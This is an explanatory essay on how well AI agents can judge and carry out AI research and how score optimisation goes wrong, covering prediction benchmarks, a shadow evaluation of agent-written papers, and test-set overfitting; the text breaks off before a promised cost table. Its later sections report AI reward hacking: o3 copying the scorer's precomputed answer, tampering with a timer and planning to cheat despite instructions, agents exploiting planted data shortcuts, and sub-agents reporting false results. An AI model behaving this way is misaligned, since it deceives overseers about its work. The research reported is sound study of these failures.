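A developer can use the results of past experiments as an answer key instead of running new ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training. Their system reads descriptions of both ideas without the results and predicts which did better. The correct answer is the idea that won on most of the benchmarks in the published paper comparing them.

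GPT-4.1 got about 52% of pairs right, even with a tool for finding related papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it got 77% of 1,585 new pairs right. Also training it on its own written reasoning removed the gain, perhaps because reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is often unsound.

On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, but the result suggests that experts are poor at this task too. On 33 pairs with unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each of these 33 pairs compared a new idea with an existing method, so if most of the new ideas failed, always picking the existing method would also have scored well.

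The system might rely on superficial clues, since researchers usually describe their own method in most detail and report that it won. Wen and colleagues therefore tested whether accuracy fell when the newer, longer or more complicated idea lost. Accuracy mostly held up, but one of the largest drops was from 81% to 62%, when the more specialised idea was the worse one. They acknowledge that they can't rule out other shortcuts.

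Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used RLVR to train models on the same task. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, where existing scores determine the correct answer, so no reward requires a new experiment. A prediction counts only if the model picks the correct idea in both orders, which lowers the score for random guessing to 25%. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 71% after reinforcement learning, compared with 61% for GPT-5. Ordinary training on the answers, without reasoning, reached 77%.

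Part of that skill was specific to the field. Mule and her colleagues trained their models on language tasks. On leaderboards from other areas, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the best model got 49% right, against 46% for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning also produced reward hacking. One model stopped writing reasoning but still received the small reward for using the right format. When Mule and her colleagues penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another model began to justify its choices by calling one idea more recent, although the descriptions had no dates. The verifier checked only the prediction, so the models weren't rewarded for explaining their choices properly.

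Predicting a winner among published ideas is also easier than predicting an exact result in the middle of a project. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt. Repeating the last score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation in training and scoring makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Forecasts are improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier is rising, so models seem to have become better at choosing experiments without becoming much better at predicting their exact scores.

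### Comparing a model's next step with a person's

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compares next steps proposed by models with those chosen by Anthropic researchers. Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments at which a researcher was about to take a detour. It gave models only the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, won 64%.

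Those were moments when people had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If those rates hold in general, a model's suggestion would win more than half of all comparisons only if over two-thirds of researchers' decisions were detours, since

$$0.64p+0.20(1-p)>0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p>0.68$$

Anthropic uses the 129 moments to compare models with one another, and does not present the test as a fair contest between people and models. The rise from 51% to 64% is encouraging as a comparison between models, but the test treats Claude's opinion as the truth. Claude judges with information about where the researcher's choice led, but nobody carried out the model's proposal, so an attractive suggestion that would have failed after two days of work could still win. A company could check by running both options,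 which would require a second experiment for every decision.

### Citations, preferences and rubrics

None of these tests measures whether a problem was worth working on. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to measure this in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They paired papers from the same field and year and trained models to predict which had more citations. Their most accurate model, trained on over 700,000 pairs, was right 83% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5.4. Their model was equally accurate on papers published after the training data ended.

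A smaller version of this judge then supplied rewards for a model that proposes follow-up ideas. The model writes $G$ ideas for the same starting paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its share of wins:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

where $s(o_i,o_j)$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. With eight ideas, one that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7.

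Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was still 73% when the judge used in training had not been trained on citations, so most of the improvement came from training against any language model's opinion. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas by experiment. The citation-trained judge also predicted how much online attention a paper would get about as well as it predicted reviewers' scores. It may have learned what researchers notice, which overlaps with what is useful but also depends on fashion.

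*TastyBench* also uses citations as its ground truth, but measures how quickly they accumulate. Its designers think this favours improvements that many other projects can use straight away. This measure would undervalue an idea whose importance becomes clear only years later. Another post about the benchmark, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, presents it as early work and describes a move towards tasks that cover the whole research cycle, with an emphasis on the parts other than engineering.

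Expert preferences are available sooner than citations, but experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of safety proposals, reports that researchers' first judgments agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after researchers discussed their differences and the team kept only judgments made with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs whose scores were far apart raised it to 77%. The remaining labels are more reliable, but they leave out the close calls that researchers find hardest. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that training on one such benchmark would improve a model's taste in general, and thought models would already be much better if that were easy.

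A rubric can only reward what its author thought to list. The judge that scored replications in Replica could reward an experiment for supporting a paper's claim because the paper stated the claim. But for an original proposal, somebody has to decide in advance what a good one would look like, and an unusual idea may be good for reasons that aren't on the list.

### Taste as a product of choosing

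A different account of taste gives external rewards a smaller role. People develop good judgment from late, noisy and incomplete feedback by forming their own sense of whether an attempt is going well, which outside feedback only has to correct occasionally. On this view, AI lacks taste mainly because it has little control over what it learns from. During pretraining, a model does not control which text comes next, and in most later training it works on problems that somebody else has chosen.

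The argument relies on the general claim that training improves the decisions a learner actually makes. In a classic experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One walked around a chamber while the other rode in a gondola and saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements by sight. Similarly, a child who chooses her own science project learns something about which questions are worth asking, while a child who is given a project learns mostly how to carry it out. An agent trained on tasks like TasteVal's would practise choosing experiments but not choosing problems.

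Studies of kittens and schoolchildren are weak evidence about language models, and GPT-4.1 learned to predict which ideas would win without choosing any experiments. But the account is mainly about the taste needed to pursue an idea that most experts consider wrong, which differs greatly from picking the better of two existing ideas. Its remedy is to let an agent choose a question, design and run the experiments, and learn from how the project turns out. The agent would still need some outside feedback to keep its judgment from drifting, and feedback on which problem to work on can take years.

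## How do AI agents do when only people can judge the research?

TasteVal gives an agent a problem and a number to lower, but much research has no such number. Researchers may ask what something consists of, or whether a certain kind of method can work, and an expert has to read the answer to judge it. Only a few tests cover this kind of research. All are small and slow to grade, and agents have done much worse on them than on tests with a numerical score.

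### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes the most detailed of these tests, run by a team led from Princeton University. The team gave an agent the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer or remember it from training. The agent tried to answer the question and wrote its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

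The team did this with two papers. The question in the first was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The goal in the second was to build an alarm for a kind of model that makes predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given, and the alarm had to go off only when the difference hurt accuracy. It also had to exploit a feature specific to these models.

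Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had five days, which the team extended to six, along with full web access, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for GPUs. They could delegate work to other copies of the model and get reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a copy that saw only the finished PDF. The team also stepped in to fix a software bug and ask for more readable rewrites.

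| Criterion | Personality traits | Alarm for tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Beforehand, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance that a reviewer would at least weakly accept an agent's paper, and their median estimate was 30%. At that rate, two rejections out of two would happen about half the time ($0.7^2 = 0.49$), so the verdicts alone are weak evidence about how often agents would succeed. The written reviews and the agents' logs are more informative.

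### Sound experiments and early commitments

The agents did the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and much like their own early ideas.

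The agents first ran into trouble when they had to decide which hypotheses to keep. The agent working on personality had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but it tried one, saw some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments with mostly artificial changes to the data. It had 110 hours left, but instead of trying a fundamentally different approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no signal from inside the model could work as the alarm. Both agents had started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one.

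Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper on the alarm, called its main argument a "proof by example" fallacy. But he also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work. The agent was probably right about those signals, and its mistake was to generalize from them to all the others. A program could have confirmed every measurement in the paper without detecting that mistake.

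David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personality, thought one of its results was significant. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not. One of the agent's AI reviewers had dismissed this kind of result as nearly true by definition, so judges can disagree about the value of even a single finding.

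The team found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented its results. Copies working under the main agents reported false results five times, and the main agents caught all five. In InnovationEval, by contrast, agents repeated runs until their scores looked better. The shadow evaluation had no score to raise, which may partly explain the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

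### Reviews that didn't change the research

The agents got plenty of criticism. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the copy that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance. It was still too lenient, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the authors rejected outright. But it made many of the same objections as the authors. It pointed out that the agent had hand-picked its personality traits, and that failing with six signals doesn't prove that every signal fails.

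The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They gave the serious objections about the same weight as the many minor ones. They also paid too much attention to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

If AI reviewers can already recognise good research that agents cannot yet produce, developers could use their reviews as a training reward. The Princeton team raises this possibility but can't establish it, because both papers were poor. A reviewer that rejected everything would have judged both correctly, but it would be useless for training because it would give every attempt the same score. A fair test would give the reviewer good and bad papers on the same question and compare its ranking with the experts' ranking.

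Agents can learn from a judge when its feedback is simple. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a prompt or a small program that generates text, and a judge scores the text using a hidden rubric. The agent has to work out what the judge rewards from a limited number of scores. Leading models did better with more scores, although by default they didn't use all the scores available to them. Claude Fable 5 did best with few scores but stopped improving at the largest number of scores, where it did about as well as the older Opus 4.6. These tasks return a number for each piece of text, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluation got lists of objections to days of work and had to decide which ones mattered.

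### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In November 2026, METR's update on time horizons also covered tasks that depend on judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which draws on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

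Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". If the newer rating and the finding that no design was useful are both right, a design can clear the bar without being one that METR's staff would want to use.

It is also hard to tell how much progress the change in rating represents. METR can calculate that time horizons double every few months because it measures them in hours, but ratings like "clearly below" and "borderline above" don't give a doubling time. Raters may also raise their standards as competent designs become common. Matt Putz, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

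Scoring arguments is easier to turn into an automatic test than designing evaluations. People need to rate a set of arguments only once, and a program can then compare any model's ratings with theirs. METR included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, called LMCA, in its pre-release tests of Opus 5.5. Such a dataset can show whether a model recognises a good argument, at least by the raters' standards. It can't score an argument that nobody has rated, so a person has to read each new argument, just as a person has to read each new evaluation design.

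### Peer review as a verifier

Conferences already collect human judgments of research on a large scale, so their decisions might serve as a verifier. The best-known attempt to use them this way involved the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another leading conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

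Workshops are less selective than the conferences they belong to, and this one accepted about 70% of submissions. If the AI Scientist's papers had been typical submissions, about two of the three would have passed on average, and the chance of one or none passing would have been

$$0.3^3 + 3 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^2 \approx 22\%$$

The result is therefore consistent with papers of average quality for the workshop or well below it. In the same year, ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi to its main programme. That programme is much harder to get into than the workshop, but people had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

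An acceptance is also weak evidence if nobody knows how many papers the developers submitted. If each paper has a 10% chance of being accepted, developers who submit 20 have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and generating 20 papers costs little.

Reviewers often disagree even about papers written by people. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of all papers, so peer review is better than chance, but not by much. Such noisy verdicts could still serve as a reward, but each one takes several people hours of work and arrives months later.

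Automated reviewers are much faster than human ones. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes the one built for the AI Scientist. A language model writes several reviews of each paper, using the NeurIPS guidelines and some examples of human reviews. A model acting as area chair, the person who oversees a paper's reviewers, then combines them. Combining the reviews makes the verdict steadier but doesn't correct a mistake they all share. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of how predictable acceptance is, uses an agent that reads a paper's text, looks at images of its pages and has to tie each strength and weakness to something specific in the paper. Even if such a reviewer learned to reproduce one committee's decisions perfectly, it would disagree with a second committee about a quarter of the time.

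Both of these reviewers judge a paper by reading it, but some faults are visible only in the code and data. ResearchArena is a simple set-up in which coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex take computer-science projects from idea to finished paper. Checking the code and data revealed faults in the agents' papers that weren't visible in the manuscripts, and ResearchArena's developers concluded that an automated reviewer can't be trusted alone.

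The shadow evaluation's paper on the alarm shows how this can happen. The agent reported that its general-purpose alarm beat two leading methods on artificial changes to the data. But it had written its own version of one of those methods, although the original code was public, so its alarm may have beaten only a poor copy. Nguyen asked for a comparison with the original, which rereading could not replace. He also noticed that the main text and an appendix described the alarm's decision rule differently. The alarm also did much worse on real changes than on artificial ones. Its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

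### Why were the scores so low?

Eleven of the twelve collaborators thought that a better scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent, would or might fix a failure to meet even a moderate standard. The two main runs gave some support for this view. OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold used in both, had a bug that forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Other failures would be easy to prevent with code. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit, which would have meant rejection without review. Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.

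As a check, the team reran the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early, an outer loop sent it back to work with a new review. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset to test on, unlike Opus 4.8 in most of its experiments, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

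Instructions did less to improve the agents' judgment. The team told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a reviewing copy of the agent agreed that they had explored enough, but they still committed early. They could have handed the question to a copy with no memory of the failed approaches, but rarely did. When the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after some pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the agents had done in their research. A scaffold could force an agent to start afresh every day, but the agent would still have to recognise which attempts deserved the remaining time.

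Noisy grading is a less likely explanation, because reviewers disagree most about borderline papers and these two were far from borderline. Bias is a more serious worry. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked, in a comment he said he wouldn't put in a review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. The leading members of the Princeton team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. But the main objections don't depend on any reviewer's preferred approach, and the agents' own AI reviews had raised several of them.

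Poor judgment is the best remaining explanation for the central failures, since the agents had money, time and relevant criticism but didn't use them well. The team's members disagree about whether to call this poor judgment, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed.

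This weakness may not last. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and produced papers the team considered too poor to send to the reviewers, so more thinking evidently helped. Newer models have since come out, and the team plans to test some of them on more papers. A human comparison would also help, because the original authors had months and far more GPU time, and nobody has tested other researchers on the same questions with a six-day limit.

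## What goes wrong when automated research optimises a score?

Expert reviews of research are slow and expensive, so a company that automates research will rely on scores wherever it can. Most of these scores are proxy metrics, which stand in for a goal that is harder to measure. For example, the loss of a small model stands in for the quality of a large one. Optimising a proxy metric tends to weaken its link to the goal, because some changes improve the score without advancing the goal. Economists and AI researchers call this a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It can be severe in automated research, where an agent tries hundreds or thousands of changes and keeps whichever score best.

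### Picking the luckiest run

A score can mislead even if every experiment is run honestly. Suppose an agent tests ten changes that have no effect, so their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. On average, the best of the ten will look 1.54 standard deviations better than it is, according to a table from the University of Washington. For the best of 100, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51.

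*Pre-training under infinite compute* measured a standard deviation of 0.008 nats between runs. With that much noise, the best of ten changes that have no effect would appear to lower the loss by about 0.012 nats, and the best of 100 by about 0.020. If the reducible loss is 1 nat and the scaling exponent α is 0.05, these apparent gains are equivalent to using 28% and 50% more compute.

Usually some changes do help. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true effects and $\sigma$ that of the noise. If both follow normal distributions, the expected share of the winner's measured lead that is real is

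$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

When $\tau$ equals $\sigma$, half of the lead is real. Once an agent has found the easy improvements and $\tau$ has fallen to a third of $\sigma$, only a tenth of the lead is real. The top-scoring change is still the best choice, but the agent will greatly overestimate its value.

The remedy is to rerun the winner with new random seeds, because the new scores played no part in its selection. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that does this with few extra runs. It first measures how much the score varies between seeds, then judges each experiment on one run, and then reruns only the top few candidates. If an agent has tried 100 changes with one run each, running the best five four more times each adds 20 runs, whereas doing so for every change would add 400.

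The code is another source of luck, since two programs can implement the same idea differently. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared selected programs with newly written programs for the same ideas on 31 classification tasks. The selected programs were about 0.4 percentage points more accurate. That figure is shaky, because in one version of the analysis nearly all of the advantage came from a single task. Ning and colleagues also calculated that, with a fixed budget, writing another program for an idea was more informative than running the same program with a second seed, unless writing it used roughly ten or more times as much of the budget as a run.

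### A lucky test or a lucky model

A model can score highly because it happened to suit the test questions or because its training happened to go well. A fresh test set exposes the first kind of luck. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so almost none of their advantage carried over to the other images.

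This was true only of long, stable training. When Jordan trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, which means some of those models really were better than others. Research agents often rely on short runs, such as the five-minute ones in Karpathy's autoresearch, so they may often produce models that really are better, but only by chance.

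A training run can produce a good model by luck. A company that only wants a good model can keep it, but a company that wants a good method needs one that will work again when the luck is different. Testing the model on a fresh test set would confirm that the model is good, but would not correct the false impression that the method made it good. Only retraining can correct that, and it takes as much compute as the original experiment.

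A team can identify the noisiest benchmarks with less compute by comparing the scores of versions of one model saved near the end of training. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. The benchmarks on which these models' scores varied most were also the ones on which a single model's score fluctuated most near the end of training.

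### Leaderboards that hide failed attempts

Readers can allow for a score being the best of several attempts only if they know how many attempts there were. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

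Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would look about 20 points better than it is.

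The team recommends that the leaderboard publish every score and suggests a limit of three private versions at a time. The limit would reduce the bias but not remove it, since three identical versions would still inflate the best score by about 8 points. These rules would also take away some of developers' freedom to test unfinished models in private. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the test with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Meta.

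Agents can hide failed attempts too, as they did in InnovationEval. A company can prevent this more easily than a leaderboard can by having the sandbox log every run.

### Wearing out a test set

An agent that sees a score after every attempt can raise its score more by combining attempts than by picking the luckiest one. On a test with 10,000 yes-or-no answers decided by coin flips, which no method can predict, the best of 1,000 random submissions would score about 51.6%. If the agent instead reversed the answers in every submission that scored below 50%, then took a majority vote of all 1,000 on each answer, the combined submission would score about 60% on this test and 50% on any new one.

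Competition organisers have worried about this for years. Kaggle limits how often people can submit and keeps part of each test set hidden until the end. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a stricter rule for the public scores. Their mechanism shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the error in the best score is at most on the order of

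$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Under Kaggle's system, the possible error grows with $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes the possible error ten times as large, but raises the Ladder's limit on error by only 26%.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported that the Ladder can allow severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the test data must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. This matters for automated research because a thousand agents that share their results are much like one participant with a thousand accounts. The Ladder would also make a poor training reward, because most attempts would get the same score.

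In practice, people overfitted less than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and hidden scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting, even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions. The effects among top entries were usually below one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had unusual data. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another drew all its data from seven people.

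In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, published the same year, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had been fitting the old test, later models should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. When a score serves as an agent's reward, the ranking of models matters more than their absolute accuracy, so even these large drops would have done little harm.

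### Do agents overfit more than people?

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with agents built on Claude Opus. The agents worked on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling, and tried up to several hundred times on each. They saw their scores but not the validation examples. Scores on a hidden test set rose along with the scores they saw, and the agents did just as well when they learned only whether an attempt had beaten the previous best.

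Bertran and colleagues think the agents avoided overfitting because successful methods can be described briefly. They had a model summarise each improved method in at most 32 tokens, then gave the summary and the training data to a new agent. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came close to the original score or beat it. A summary that short can hardly contain details specific to thousands of validation examples.

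Their mathematics also gives an idea of what would happen with thousands of attempts. If an agent learns only whether each attempt improved on the best, the gap between its visible and true accuracy is very unlikely to exceed

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples, $N$ is the number of different sequences of feedback the agent could have received, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With seven improvements in 50 attempts and 5,000 examples, the limit is 4.7 percentage points. With seven improvements in 5,000 attempts, it rises only to 7.1. But with 50 attempts and just 100 examples, it is 33 points. The size of the test set therefore matters far more than the number of attempts.

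That is a concern for developers who shrink tasks to save time. For example, the artificial tasks in *Synthetic Sandbox* have only 50 to 200 data samples each. The argument from short descriptions may also fail during reinforcement learning, because feedback then changes the model's weights, which can store far more information than 32 tokens.

Other evidence is less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some overfitting of this kind in about 40% of automated searches for good training settings. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports a gap between validation and test scores on MLE-bench. It attributes the gap to agents reporting misleading scores for their own work, lucky splits of the data, and the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final answer. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that agents often failed to submit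 their best solution because they trusted their validation scores. It tested stricter validation instructions, but had too few runs to tell whether they helped.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Bertran and colleagues controlled the validation data themselves. When they let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved results had a validation score more than 10% better than the hidden score. Much of the remedy is therefore to keep the examples and the scoring program where agents can't access them.

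*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) recommends going further and using two scores, an easily computed one to guide the search and a protected one to decide what counts as a discovery. The protected score must be calculated on data that nobody has used, and it gradually becomes less useful if the agent or its developers keep acting on the results.

### Cheating on the score

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that leading models often tried to cheat on METR's tests. One program that was supposed to do a calculation quickly instead found the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of attempts at HCAST, a collection of general software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and o3 cheated in every attempt at one of those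 tasks.

METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, though the harder tasks could also explain it. If access to the program was the cause, hiding it would help. But agents need quick feedback to do this kind of research, and a program they can run is the easiest way to provide it.

Telling o3 not to cheat did very little to stop it. METR tried several such instructions on one task, with 20 attempts for each, and o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts. It did so in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. After producing one such plan, o3 answered all ten times it was asked that the plan went against what the user wanted. METR knew of only one comparable case of cheating among the people who had tried its tasks, even though they were paid for high scores.

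Newer research agents also exploit flaws in the data. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three prediction tasks. In one, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent can look up a user's usual value instead of learning to predict it, but the lookup fails for new users. Judges classified 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

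Some of those runs may reflect poor judgement more than dishonesty. Using a customer's past values is a standard method, and a good one if the same customers will return. In most of the runs that the judges flagged, though, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its own method. The agents were more honest on a task with random labels, where there was nothing to find, and the judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of their judgements.

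Published rates of cheating vary too much for one figure to describe research agents in general. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models without encouraging them to cheat, and found rates of 30.5% on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on kernel tasks. But in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent at first cheated on 55% of kernel tasks. Studies also define cheating differently, which explains part of such variation. *SpecBench* (2026) counts any gain on the public score without a gain on the private one, which includes honest overfitting. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that these rates depend on the task and on the software around the model.

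Optimising a score doesn't always make cheating worse. The agent that started at 55% repeatedly rewrote its own software, and the experiment kept versions that scored higher on other tasks. Its cheating rate fell to 32%, compared with 39% for a version that people had designed. Nobody knows which rewrites caused the fall. The experiment changed only the software around a model, and training the model itself may have the opposite effect. The survey cites one benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, while a related model trained further with reinforcement learning cheated 13.9% of the time.

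**Auditors.** A company can have another model look for cheating, as TasteVal does with its monitor for the Coder's reports. METR compared such a monitor with a simple search for suspiciously high scores. In one set of runs, the two methods together found five cheating attempts, of which the monitor caught four and the search three. Both raised many false alarms, so people had to review what they flagged.

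Bertran and colleagues' short summaries provide another check. If a new agent can't reproduce a gain from a summary, the gain probably came from the validation examples. With summaries of up to 128 tokens, this test caught all 38 overfitted results and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. But it would probably miss the shortcut with repeated users, because "look up each user's average" fits in a short summary and works without seeing the test answers. Prasad and colleagues had planted that shortcut, so they knew to catch it with a hidden test that contains only new users.

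METR warns that punishing a model whenever an auditor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the auditor can't see, and suggests repairing the scoring program instead. Each repair takes a person's time and fixes only a loophole that somebody has found.

### Narrow gains and hidden costs

A real improvement on a fresh test can still be too narrow to matter. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. With 70% Arena data, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks hardly improved. New questions of the same kind wouldn't have shown that the gain was narrow, because the model really had become better at answering them.

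The most useful check on a new training method is often to try it on a larger model. Karpathy's 20 changes passed such a test, and he saved compute by testing them all together. Suppose an agent has made 700 small runs and a team wants to check 20 changes on a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. Each large run takes as much compute as 100 small ones. Testing all 20 changes at once would add 14% to the compute used in the search, but wouldn't show which of them work. Testing each one separately would take almost three times as much compute as the search.

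A score can also rise while something it doesn't measure gets worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's method in InnovationEval made training much slower, and some agents in MLS-Bench built larger models when nothing limited model size. The usual remedy is to measure the other quantities too and reject any change that makes one of them clearly worse. But if a team adds 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Requiring stronger evidence of harm before rejecting a change would prevent most false alarms, but it would also let the team accept more harmful changes.

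Safety is harder to protect in this way because many safety properties have no reliable score. METR points out that capability research has more robust measures, such as loss and running time, than safety research. Reward hacking could therefore hold back automated safety research while leaving much capability research unaffected.

### The price of a repaired score

The cost of these repairs depends on whether a company checks a few final results or every attempt. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 experiments of one GPU-hour each, at $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of $2,000. The table gives illustrative costs for checking its best work, excluding the cost of running the agent.

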